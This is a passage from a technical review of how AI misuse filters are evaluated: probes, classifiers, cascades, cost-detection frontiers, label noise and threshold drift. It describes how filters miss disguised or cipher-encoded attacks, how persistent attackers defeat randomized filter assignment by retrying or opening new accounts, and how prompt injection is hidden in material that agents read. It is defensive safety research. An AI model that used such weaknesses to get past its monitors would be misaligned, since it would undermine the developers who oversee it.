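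The weights also imply a price for a missed attack. Suppose that each missed attack costs $c_M$, each blocked harmless request costs $c_F$, and a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks. The expected cost per request is $\pi c_M M + (1-\pi) c_F F$, where $M$ is the miss rate and $F$ the false positive rate on ordinary prompts. For weights of $w$ and 50 to match these costs,

$$\frac{c_M}{c_F} = \frac{w}{50} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

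With one attack in 100,000 requests, a weight of 5 makes a missed attack as bad as about 10,000 blocked harmless requests, and a weight of 1 makes it as bad as about 2,000. With one attack in 1,000 requests, those figures fall to about 100 and 20. Kramár and colleagues weight ordinary prompts heavily because attacks are rare, but developers who adopt these weights also need to know how rare attacks are on their own service.

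### What the test sets contain

Synthetic attacks are the easiest to collect in large numbers. For their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues made about 4,000 by rewriting a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, partly in ways that the filters had not seen in training. Such sets contain less information than their size suggests. The largest attack set at Google DeepMind has 17,108 jailbreak prompts, but all of them are variants of the short attacks in another test set, which has at most 918. A filter that misses one of those short attacks may also miss many of its variants.

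Transcripts from red-teaming are closer to what a determined attacker would try. Cunningham and colleagues used about 2,500 of them in 2025. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they used about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. However, the red-teamers were attacking earlier filters, so they had no chance to adapt to the one under test. Counting the vulnerabilities that red-teamers find in a live system avoids this problem but takes far more work.

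The false positive rate depends heavily on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. Google DeepMind's ordinary prompts come mainly from user traffic with personal information removed. Its harmless security questions include requests to explain a past data breach or to check code for vulnerabilities. Flash flagged about 0.3% of the short ordinary prompts but 14% of the short security questions. Another set contains harmless conversations that imitate gradual attacks. The published rates on it are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably has only 61 conversations.

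*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a filter is responsible for, compares the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks with the share of harmless ones. For one text filter, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless requests but only 22 with harmless requests designed to be difficult, so its false positive rate must have been 65 points higher on the difficult ones. For another filter, the false positive rate was just 9 points higher, so a test on ordinary traffic alone would have made the two filters look more alike than they are. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes, whose low false positive rate on one harmless benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

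### Grading harm and errors in the labels

In Anthropic's human red-teaming, a reply counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers on a rubric of key information. For the synthetic jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues tested, the grader first converted disguised text, such as text in a cipher, into plain English. To count as harmful, a reply then had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, including two distinct harmful ones, and pass a check that it answered the original question. More attacks count as successful under this lower bar for detail, so the 4.4% success rate from that test can't be compared directly with rates that use the bar of one half.

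Grading with rubrics can also make a filter look weaker or stronger than it is. The grader did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information that would help someone carry out an attack. The very long answers that exploited the grading could make the filter look too weak; Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring replies were much less useful than the unguarded model's. A reply with a few critical details and little else could make the filter look too strong.

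Cybersecurity experts at Google DeepMind labelled the short attacks. Rewriting an attack as a story can make it harmless, so Kramár and colleagues count a rewritten attack as successful only if the reply is at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. They still suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses on their jailbreak set.

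Even a small share of wrong labels matters when the permitted false positive rate is very low. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the supposedly harmless cases is in fact harmful, the measured rate is

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{FPR} + \varepsilon\,\text{TPR}.$$

If one conversation in 2,000 in the calibration data is harmful and the filter catches 95% of such cases, correct flags counted as false alarms use up almost half of a 0.1% limit, and the developer sets the threshold higher than necessary. If 2% of the examples labeled as attacks are harmless, a perfect filter appears to miss 2% of attacks. How researchers find their attacks can also bias the results. In the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, the red-team prompts were those whose answers a reply filter had judged harmful, so the set leaves out any attack that fooled that filter.

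### When traffic or the guarded model changes

A threshold that gives a tolerable false positive rate on one kind of text may give too many false positives on another. Kramár and colleagues test this by choosing thresholds on ordinary non-coding prompts and applying them to coding prompts. Length can have a larger effect. At the same threshold, one of their probes flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts and 82% of very long ones.

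The detection rate can also change while the false positive rate stays about the same. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta. The classifier caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an AI agent reads, it caught 54% of attacks while blocking 10% of harmless cases. Its training covered harmful content, which only partly overlaps with such attacks.

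Updating the guarded model can change a probe's false positive rate, as a change in traffic can, because the probe then reads activations that differ from those in its training data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the guarded model with an updated version, and scored the same prompts again. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

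The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so it gave almost no warning. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim also reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. In all nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, this brought the false positive rate back to its target without any new labels. Checking how many attacks the filter catches at the new threshold still requires labelled harmful prompts.

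## How the cost-detection frontier is drawn

A developer choosing among filters can plot how much compute each one uses against the share of attacks it misses. The developer can then rule out any filter that uses more compute and misses more attacks than another. The remaining filters form the cost-detection frontier, which shows the lowest miss rate available at each level of compute.

### Dominance at a fixed false positive rate

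Filter $i$ dominates filter $j$ if it is at least as good on both cost $c$ and miss rate $m$, and better on one of them:

$$c_i \le c_j, \qquad m_i \le m_j, \qquad \text{with at least one strict inequality.}$$

Filters can be compared only at equal false positive rates, so the developer first sets each filter's threshold to flag the same share of harmless traffic, such as 0.1%. The choice of rate can change the ranking. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives an example with three classifiers in which each of three limits on false positives favours a different one.

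The table shows six hypothetical filters, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Cost is measured as a share of the guarded model's compute, so filter A could be a probe and filter E could be a classifier as large as the guarded model.

| Filter | Compute cost | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% |
| B | 4% | 10% |
| C | 9% | 9% |
| D | 25% | 4% |
| E | 100% | 3% |
| F | 12% | 11% |

B dominates F, which has three times the compute cost and misses more attacks. Among the other five, each increase in compute cost brings a lower miss rate, so none dominates another and all five are on the frontier.

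One filter can dominate another even when their compute use is uncertain. In the 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues, the moving-average probe outscored a standalone classifier that used 2% of the guarded model's compute. The probe's listed figure of 0.1% is only illustrative, but its true compute use would have to be 20 times higher to equal the classifier's.

### Three ways to join the points

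Kramár and colleagues consider three ways to draw the frontier between tested points: a step, a straight line and a curve that does better than the line.

Drawing the frontier as a step is the most cautious option. With a compute budget of 8%, a developer who has to pick a single filter can do no better than B, so the frontier stays at a miss rate of 10% until the budget reaches the 9% that C requires.

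The straight line is lower, and a developer can reach it by assigning requests to filters at random. Suppose that the system sends each request to D with probability $q$ and to B otherwise. Its average cost and miss rate are

$$c = (1-q)\,c_B + q\,c_D, \qquad m = (1-q)\,m_B + q\,m_D.$$

The false positive rate stays at 0.1%, because both filters have that rate. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the system moves along the straight line from B to D. To match C's compute cost of 9%, $q$ has to be $(9-4)/(25-4)$, or about 0.24. The mixture then misses $10 - 0.24 \times 6$, or about 8.6%, of attacks, while C misses 9%, so the mixture dominates C even though no single filter does.

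With random assignment, the frontier is the lower convex hull of the points, the path of a string pulled tight beneath them. Here it runs through A, B, D and E and passes below C. Provost and Fawcett prove the corresponding result for ROC curves, using a weighted coin to decide which of two classifiers handles each case.

Random assignment may achieve more than the hull in the example shows, because only the average false positive rate has to be 0.1%. If D gains more detection than B from each additional false alarm, the developer can loosen D's threshold and tighten B's. The mixture then catches more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

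The system can get below the straight line only if it uses information about the request to choose a filter, as a cascade does. The points in DeepMind's plot are already cascades with different thresholds, and the lines joining them on the hull come from choosing between cascades at random. Kramár and colleagues mention that a model trained to decide which requests need the more compute-intensive classifier might do better, but training would be more complex.

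Logarithmic axes make these lines easy to misread. Costs between 0.1% and 100% are hard to show on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one the mixtures of B and D form a curve that lies above the straight line between the two points. At a cost of 9%, that straight line is at a miss rate of about 7.3%, which no mixture of the two filters at these thresholds can reach at that cost.

A logarithmic axis for errors is better justified, because a score with a maximum of 1 makes steady progress look like levelling off. Wu and Wei (2026) make this point in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, where they measured how well probes work on guarded models of different sizes. In their main example, the error (one minus the AUROC) fell from 0.18 to 0.056 as the guarded model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, following a roughly straight line when both axes were logarithmic.

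Wu and Wei use such fitted lines to predict the error of probes before anyone trains them. Their predictions for the next larger model were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. These predictions are useful for planning, but an error of 0.02 is more than a third of 0.056. A fitted curve is therefore weaker evidence than a hull, where every point is a filter or mixture of filters that a developer already has.

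### Random assignment and repeated attempts

Random assignment doesn't help a developer who only wants the lowest miss rate. A mixture's miss rate is a weighted average of its two filters' rates, so it can't be lower than the better filter's rate. The same is true of any weighted sum of cost and misses. As Kramár and colleagues show, some corner of the hull always minimizes such a sum, and each corner is a single system with fixed thresholds. Random assignment is useful only when a budget or a target falls between two corners.

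Attackers can also exploit the random choice of filter. In the mixture of B and D, a jailbreak that gets past B but not D has a 76% chance of succeeding on each attempt. One that gets past D but not B has a 24% chance on each attempt, and a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with any prompt that at least one of the filters misses. If B also misses everything that D misses, 10% of attacks eventually succeed, the same share as with B alone, which uses less than half as much compute. If the two filters miss entirely different attacks, the share is 14%.

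Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, make the general argument that a randomized classifier that handles an input correctly with probability $p$ does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, while a deterministic one gives the same answer every time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that even 99% accuracy on each case will probably lead to an error within a few hundred attempts. A randomized classifier can also treat the same person differently for the same request. Kramár and colleagues likewise caution that randomized policies may be undesirable in misuse filters.

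A system could make the assignment repeatable by basing it on the user's account or the text of the request. But an attacker can open another account or change a few words, and each change gives a new random assignment.

Without random assignment, filter C becomes an option again because it is the best single filter for any budget from 9% up to 25%. The step-shaped frontier is therefore a safer guide than the convex hull for a filter that attackers can query repeatedly.

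### Choosing an operating point

A developer with a fixed compute budget chooses the option with the lowest miss rate within that budget. With a 10% budget, that is C, or a mixture of B and D with a miss rate of 8.3%. Provost and Fawcett show that when human reviewers can examine only a fixed number of flagged cases, the best choice also lies on the convex hull of the ROC curves.

A developer can instead set a minimum detection rate and look for the lowest compute cost that achieves it. If the filter has to catch at least 95% of attacks, the single option with the lowest compute cost is D, at 25%. A mixture that sends five in six requests to D would meet the same minimum on first attempts at a compute cost of 21.5%.

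The third option is to put a price on each missed attack. The developer then minimises

$$c + \lambda m,$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra compute cost, in percentage points, that the developer will accept to lower the miss rate by one point. The table shows the price of each step along the hull. The last column assumes that one request in 100,000 is harmful and counts in units of the compute that the guarded model needs for an average request.

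| Step | Extra compute cost | Reduction in miss rate | Extra cost per point | Extra cost per additional harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3.9 points | 10 points | 0.39 | 39,000 requests |
| B to D | 21 points | 6 points | 3.5 | 350,000 requests |
| D to E | 75 points | 1 point | 75 | 7.5 million requests |

If $\lambda$ is between 0.39 and 3.5, B is the best choice, and if it is between 3.5 and 75, D is. C is never the best choice under this rule because the step from B to C requires more compute per point of detection (5) than the step from C to D (3.2), so a developer willing to use the extra compute for C would do better with D.

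The hypothetical service with 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, makes the slope from B to D more concrete. Replacing B with D takes as much additional compute as running the guarded model on 2.1 million average requests. In return, the filter catches six more harmful requests, so each one costs as much as 350,000 ordinary requests. In general, the cost of each additional catch is

$$\frac{c_D - c_B}{m_B - m_D} \cdot \frac{g}{\pi},$$

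where $g$ is the cost of running the guarded model on an average request and $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful. If an average request costs one cent, D is worth its extra compute only if catching another harmful request is worth at least 3,500 dollars. The step from D to E would require a value of 75,000 dollars.

These prices depend heavily on $\pi$. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the price of moving from B to D would fall to 350 dollars. The prices also weight all harmful requests equally, although a universal jailbreak could matter far more than a single request.

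### Error bars on the frontier

Training the same filter twice can give two different points on the plot. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. On average, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points compared with the median version, but for half of the designs the reduction was at most about 0.3 points.

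Their error bars for probes are 95% intervals that show how much the result might change if they repeated this whole procedure. They fitted a smooth distribution to the validation and test errors of the 100 versions, drew 100 artificial versions from it, and recorded the test error of the one with the lowest validation error. They repeated the drawing and selection 20,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the recorded test errors. This is a form of bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Without the smoothing, the procedure would keep selecting the same few versions.

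Prompted language models have no training seeds to vary, and Kramár and colleagues ran them at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the output. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of test cases. With $n_g$ cases in group $g$, an error rate of $p_g$ and a weight of $w_g$, the binomial formula for the variance of the weighted error is

$$\sum_g \left(\frac{w_g}{\sum_{g'} w_{g'}}\right)^2 \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}.$$

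Applying this to the published rates gives an interval of about 0.35 points on either side of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. Some of the test-set sizes used in the calculation were inferred from those rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21% is well inside the interval. More than half of the variance comes from the 812 very long ordinary prompts.

For cascades, Kramár and colleagues combine the two kinds of interval according to the share of queries each stage decides. Since the language model decides only about 8% of queries, most of the uncertainty comes from the probe. But the probe intervals leave out the noise from the test set's limited size, so they are probably too narrow.

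Kramár and colleagues warn that most operating points on their plot of cost against error have overlapping intervals, so readers should treat the apparent order of the methods with caution. But overlap doesn't prove that two filters are equally good. Because all the filters ran on the same test prompts, comparing their mistakes prompt by prompt would be more precise than comparing their intervals.

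Some differences between probes were clear despite this uncertainty. In a bootstrap comparison, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected outperformed both linear probes in every resample. It outperformed a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, in only 51% of resamples.

Other published frontiers are based on much less data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the cost and detection of 19 prompted language models on only 49 adversarial prompts. Detection rates ranged from 49% to 96% (47 of 49 prompts), so the best and worst models clearly differ. But a single prompt changes a model's detection rate by about two percentage points, and a 95% interval for the best model runs from about 86% to 99%. The order of models with similar scores could easily change with another set of prompts.

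### Bias from selecting on test data

A frontier consists of the filters with the best measured results, and some of those results are partly luck. Suppose ten filters all have a true miss rate of 10% and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 500 attacks. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 7.9% on average. If the researcher puts that filter on the frontier, the plot will show a two-point improvement that doesn't exist.

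Choosing a probe's seed by its test error can make the probe look much better than it is. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that this would have lowered the error of their two best designs trained only on short prompts from about 2.5% to 1.7% and 1.9%. Both would then have appeared to beat Flash.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of individual probes on validation data, but they drew the cascade frontier by varying thresholds on the test data. They consider this unproblematic because they varied only one parameter. The bias is probably small, but it may not be negligible compared with the differences between methods. Each point on the hull fixes two thresholds. A pair that happens to avoid errors on two of the 812 long prompts would lower the error by 0.11 points, and Flash and Pro differ by only 0.17 points.

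Selecting on test data can cause a much larger bias when new traffic differs from the tuning data. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured this bias for routers, systems that choose which of several language models answers a request. Using HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests, it compared choosing the best single model on the evaluation data with choosing it on separate training data. With a random split, choosing on the evaluation data made the rate of harmful answers look 0.3 to 3 percentage points lower. When the evaluation requests came from categories absent from the training data, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points.

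The bias was largest with 44 models to choose from instead of two. The 11.3-point figure also depends on the graders, and fell to 1.2 points when Bhatti and Vaddina used only one of the two. These results are for routers, but a misuse filter also has to handle kinds of attack that were missing from its tuning data.

A frontier drawn with hindsight can also hide real improvements, because it compares good systems with an unattainable standard. Bhatti and Vaddina found that 16 of 96 cascades had less harm on new data than a frontier fixed in advance at the same planned budget. A hindsight frontier had hidden these improvements. The gains were at most 0.47 points, and six of the 16 cascades exceeded their planned budget in use.

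To avoid the bias, researchers can choose the filters, thresholds and mixing weights on validation data and measure the resulting systems once on test data. The plotted points may not form a convex line, and a filter on the validation frontier may be dominated on the test data. Removing that filter from the plot would reintroduce selection on test data.

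## The size of a separate classifier

The compute a standalone classifier uses grows in proportion to its number of parameters, but its accuracy doesn't. How much a larger classifier improves detection depends on its training data, the text it has to read and how small the alternative is.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Most standalone classifiers start as general language models. The developer fine-tunes the model on labelled prompts or exchanges, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for open-weight classifiers in 2023, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Llama Guard takes a list of harm categories along with the text, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category violated.

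Much of the work of building a classifier goes into preparing labelled data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team prepared 1.19 million examples for a family of classifiers called Qwen3Guard. Models with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team generated harmful replies with a model that had no such training. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to flag a prompt for its verb alone. The team then labelled the examples by a vote among several larger Qwen models.

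The mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects how strict a classifier becomes. When the Qwen3Guard team doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier labelled more borderline cases as safe. The team used this effect to train a strict version and a lenient one, then labelled the examples that the two versions classified differently as "controversial". Operators of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

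Prompting requires no training. The developer gives a general model instructions and the text, and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that combine both methods. OpenAI trained them to apply whatever written policy the developer supplies, and to reason about the text before they answer.

### Five sizes from one model family

The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison of sizes, because the researchers fine-tuned five models from the same family, Claude 3 Sonnet, on the same labelled data. The models used about 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% and 100% of the guarded model's compute.

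The researchers trained each classifier in a single pass over about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and the rest were harmless. The researchers generated the prompts from a constitution, as they had for Anthropic's first filters. They followed each prompt with a question about whether it was harmful, and the classifier learned to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not". The test attacks were the study's rewritten biology questions and red-team prompts, some disguised in unfamiliar ways.

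Detection rose with classifier size, but the gains shrank near the largest size. Cunningham and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, so the gaps have to be inferred from their comparisons with other filters. The filter with a retrained last layer did about as well as the 25% classifier and came close to the 100% one. The two largest classifiers must therefore have scored close to each other, although one used four times as much compute. The score compares classifiers at equal false positive rates, so the larger ones didn't score higher just by flagging more.

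Larger models seem to generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. On prompts like those in its training data, the retrained-layer filter predicted about as poorly as much smaller classifiers, but it did far better on the test attacks. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the better result to the larger model underneath. Size may also matter when an attacker writes in a cipher that the guarded model can read but a small classifier can't. The training data counted attempts to teach the model a new cipher as harmful, though, and a classifier might recognise such an attempt without decoding the message.

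The researchers also tested the guarded model as its own filter, without fine-tuning. They added the question about harm to the prompt and used the probability the model gave to "harmful" as the score. They describe the fine-tuned model of the same size as their best performer, so training on labelled examples worked better than instructions alone. But the prompted version needs much less compute than a separate model of that size, because the guarded model has to process the prompt anyway and only the question is extra.

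These results probably understate what small classifiers can do. Before fine-tuning, each model had trained on text in proportion to its number of parameters, so the smallest had seen less than 1% as much as the largest. A developer who planned to run a small model on every request would train it for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues note that more data, or distillation from a larger model, might favor small classifiers.

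*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues) reports a later comparison, also with false positives held equal. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 missed fewer red-team attacks than one about a third of its size. A probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, a rate between those of the two classifiers and close to that of the larger one.

### Gemini models with a fixed prompt

Google's results on cyberattacks seem to contradict this pattern, because the most expensive model was not the most accurate. Kramár and colleagues gave the same detection prompt to three Gemini 2.5 models. Google hasn't published their sizes, but Flash-Lite is the cheapest and Pro the most expensive. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

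| | Flash-Lite | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error | 3.71% | 2.04% | 2.21% |
| False positives, short security questions | 25.5% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 11.4% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 55.4% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Separation $d'$, short prompts | 1.87 | 2.44 | 2.49 |

Flash is stricter than Pro. To separate accuracy from strictness, suppose that each model has an internal score for harm, and that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

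$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. By this measure, Flash and Pro are almost equally good at telling short attacks from harmless security questions. If Flash were as lenient as Pro, with false positives on 6.7% of the security questions, it would miss about 17% of short attacks, against Pro's 16%. Flash-Lite would miss about 36%.

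The calculation assumes normal distributions, and the test seems to contain only about 149 short security questions, so the small difference between Flash and Pro is not meaningful. But the calculation suggests that moving from Flash-Lite to Flash improved detection, while moving from Flash to Pro mostly changed the model's decision threshold. Flash-Lite also missed more than half of the attacks placed in very long prompts, which accounts for about half of its gap to Flash in weighted error.

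Rewording the instructions also changed how readily the models flagged a request. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their original prompt, some much simpler and some with added instructions to correct mistakes made by existing classifiers. They tested all nine prompts on short attacks and ordinary short requests. No alternative both missed fewer attacks and flagged fewer harmless requests than the original. For each model, the nine results lay roughly on a straight line, so a prompt that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless requests. A developer can therefore use the wording as a crude threshold. Eight manual attempts can't rule out a better prompt, but they make it less likely that Pro's misses came from poor wording.

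### Open-weight classifiers

Several families of open-weight classifiers, often called guard models, come in more than one size. Their developers usually report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) and the detection rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An F1 score doesn't determine the false positive rate. If half the test cases are harmful and precision and the detection rate are both 90%, the F1 score is 90 out of 100 and the false positive rate is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic used on WildChat.

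The table gives average F1 scores for the version of Qwen3Guard that writes out its verdict. The first row is a calculation of how much compute each classifier size would add to a 27-billion-parameter guarded model if the classifier read the text once.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
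| English replies | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese replies | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Multilingual replies | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

For English prompts, 13 times as much compute raises the score by only 1.9 points. The 4-billion-parameter model provides most of that gain, and its average may be higher than the table shows, because the Qwen Team reports its strict-mode score on the WildGuardTest benchmark as 85.6 in one place and 88.4 in another. With the higher figure, its average would be 89.7.

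Size matters more in languages with less training data. On the multilingual prompts, going from the smallest model to the largest raises the English score from 90.2 to 92.1 and the average for 30 less common languages from 72.2 to 83.9. ShieldGemma, Google's older family, shows a similar pattern in the Qwen Team's tests. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than the 9-billion one on English prompts (70.0 against 70.4) but six points higher on multilingual prompts.

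The choice between strict and loose mode can affect the score more than size does. For each benchmark, the Qwen Team's averages use whichever mode scored higher, which a developer can't do for live traffic. If every benchmark used loose mode, the three models would average 84.6, 86.2 and 86.3 on English prompts. Choosing the mode for each benchmark adds three to four points, about twice as much as moving from the smallest model to the largest.

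Other developers' tests of Qwen3Guard show that larger models can score lower than smaller ones in the wrong mode. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the average score rose from 82.6 with the smallest model to 87.1 with the largest in loose mode, but fell from 79.9 to 78.9 in strict mode. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a study of Chinese text, reports the reverse. In the first three harm categories, moving from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised strict-mode scores by 3 to 5 points and lowered loose-mode scores by 3 to 4. This may be because the larger models put more borderline text in the controversial class, which helps only if the chosen mode treats such text the way the benchmark does.

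Classifiers trained specifically for a test can still benefit from size. YuFeng-XGuard's own classifier improved from 83.6 at 0.6 billion parameters to 88.4 at 8 billion. CHILLGuard's gained 4 to 12 points in the same three categories when it grew from 1.7 to 4 billion. By contrast, *UniGuard* (2026), which tested classifiers on input formats absent from their training, found that versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters did only marginally better than one with 0.6 billion. It concludes that the structure of the training data mattered more than size alone.

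Comparisons between families are weaker evidence about the effect of size. The smallest Qwen3Guard outscored the largest ShieldGemma by 18 points on English prompts with about a fortieth of the parameters, but its developers trained it on far more data than early classifiers had. The first Llama Guard had 7 billion parameters and about 14,000 training examples, according to a table in *TRACE* (2026), compared with 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard. Some of the differences in score also come from policy, because a classifier loses points whenever its definition of harm differs from the benchmark's.

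Training also made more difference than size in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. Before the safety training, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter models scored 32.1% and 32.5%. Afterwards they scored 43.6% and 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a general model, in its reasoning mode. The measure treats false positives and misses alike, so this comparison doesn't hold false positives equal either.

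The two models also differ less in compute than in size, because both are mixture-of-experts models that use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3.6 billion in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger. The compute they use depends heavily on how much text they generate before giving a verdict, which developers can influence by setting the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that in some recent launches OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning of this kind.

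### Distillation and compression

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The developer uses the large model during training, which happens once, and runs only the small one on live traffic. *HarmAug* (2024) describes a distilled classifier with 435 million parameters. To get enough harmful examples to train it, the researchers jailbroke a language model and had it write more. The paper reports that the classifier matched models of more than 7 billion parameters on F1 and on the area under the precision-recall curve, with about a sixteenth of the operations per token. Neither measure shows how many attacks the small classifier catches at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

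The Qwen Team used a larger model to correct the labels in its training data. It split the data in two, trained models on each half and used them to relabel the other half, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The corrected labels raised the 4-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 on prompts by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode, without changing the compute needed to run it. The loose-mode gain is close to the 1.2-point gap between the two smaller sizes on English prompts.

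Khatri and colleagues cite a project that shrank a classifier from 7 billion to 67 million parameters to reduce delay, with some loss of safety. Developers can also prune a model, which removes some of its weights, or quantize it, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and often time, but the number of operations stays the same, so a comparison based on operation counts won't show the benefit.

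### A newer base model

A developer can also reduce the compute a classifier uses by rebuilding it on a newer base model. Anthropic's exchange classifier used Claude Haiku 3.5, and the second stage of the later two-stage cascade used Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues report that this second-stage classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three.

They credit the improvement partly to more efficient software for running the models and partly to changes in the newer model's architecture, but don't say how much each contributed. The costs they report for whole systems imply a smaller factor, about 2.3. Both figures are large compared with the savings from modest changes in size, so a comparison between an old large classifier and a new small one may mostly measure progress in the underlying models.

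### Independence from the guarded model

A standalone classifier needs only the text of the exchange, so it can guard any model. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that a separate filter is the best option for a developer who can reach the guarded model only through an interface that hides its activations. The same classifier can protect several models. Anthropic used classifiers based on Haiku 3.5 with both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. It also found that its prompt classifier worked on whole exchanges without special training.

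The developer can also update either model without retraining the other. Replacing the guarded model can shift a probe's scores, as Shire and Kim found, but it leaves a standalone prompt classifier's scores unchanged. A reply classifier may still receive replies written in a different style. If the classifier reads its policy at run time, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, changing the rules requires no training, and Maginative reports that developers can make such changes in hours instead of weeks. However, TechInformed notes OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

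A separate classifier adds proportionally less compute as the model it guards grows. A 4-billion-parameter classifier adds only 1% to the compute of a 400-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model may be able to interpret disguised requests that the classifier can't, so a developer who keeps the same classifier for each new model saves compute but may miss more attacks.

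## Filters that reuse the guarded model's computation

A standalone classifier spends most of its compute on work that the guarded model has to do anyway. When the guarded model processes a token, its activations for that token also reflect all the text before it. The model uses these activations to choose its next token and then discards them. A filter that reads the activations before the model discards them can use a large model's processing of the text for very little extra compute.

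Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each layer, a technique that Kramár and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate two kinds of input, the layer must represent the difference in an easily read form. Researchers later used probes as monitors. Developers can also reuse the guarded model's computation by retraining a copy of its last layers as a classifier.

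### Linear probes

Let $h_t$ be the list of activations for token $t$, taken from one layer or from several layers joined end to end. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability of harm:

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum $z_t$, called the logit, is positive when the probability is above one half.

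Training changes only $w$ and $b$, so the guarded model behaves exactly as before. In the simplest case, each training prompt $i$ has a label $y_i$ (1 if harmful) and a single list of activations $h_i$, such as the average over its tokens. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \big[-y_i \ln p_i - (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

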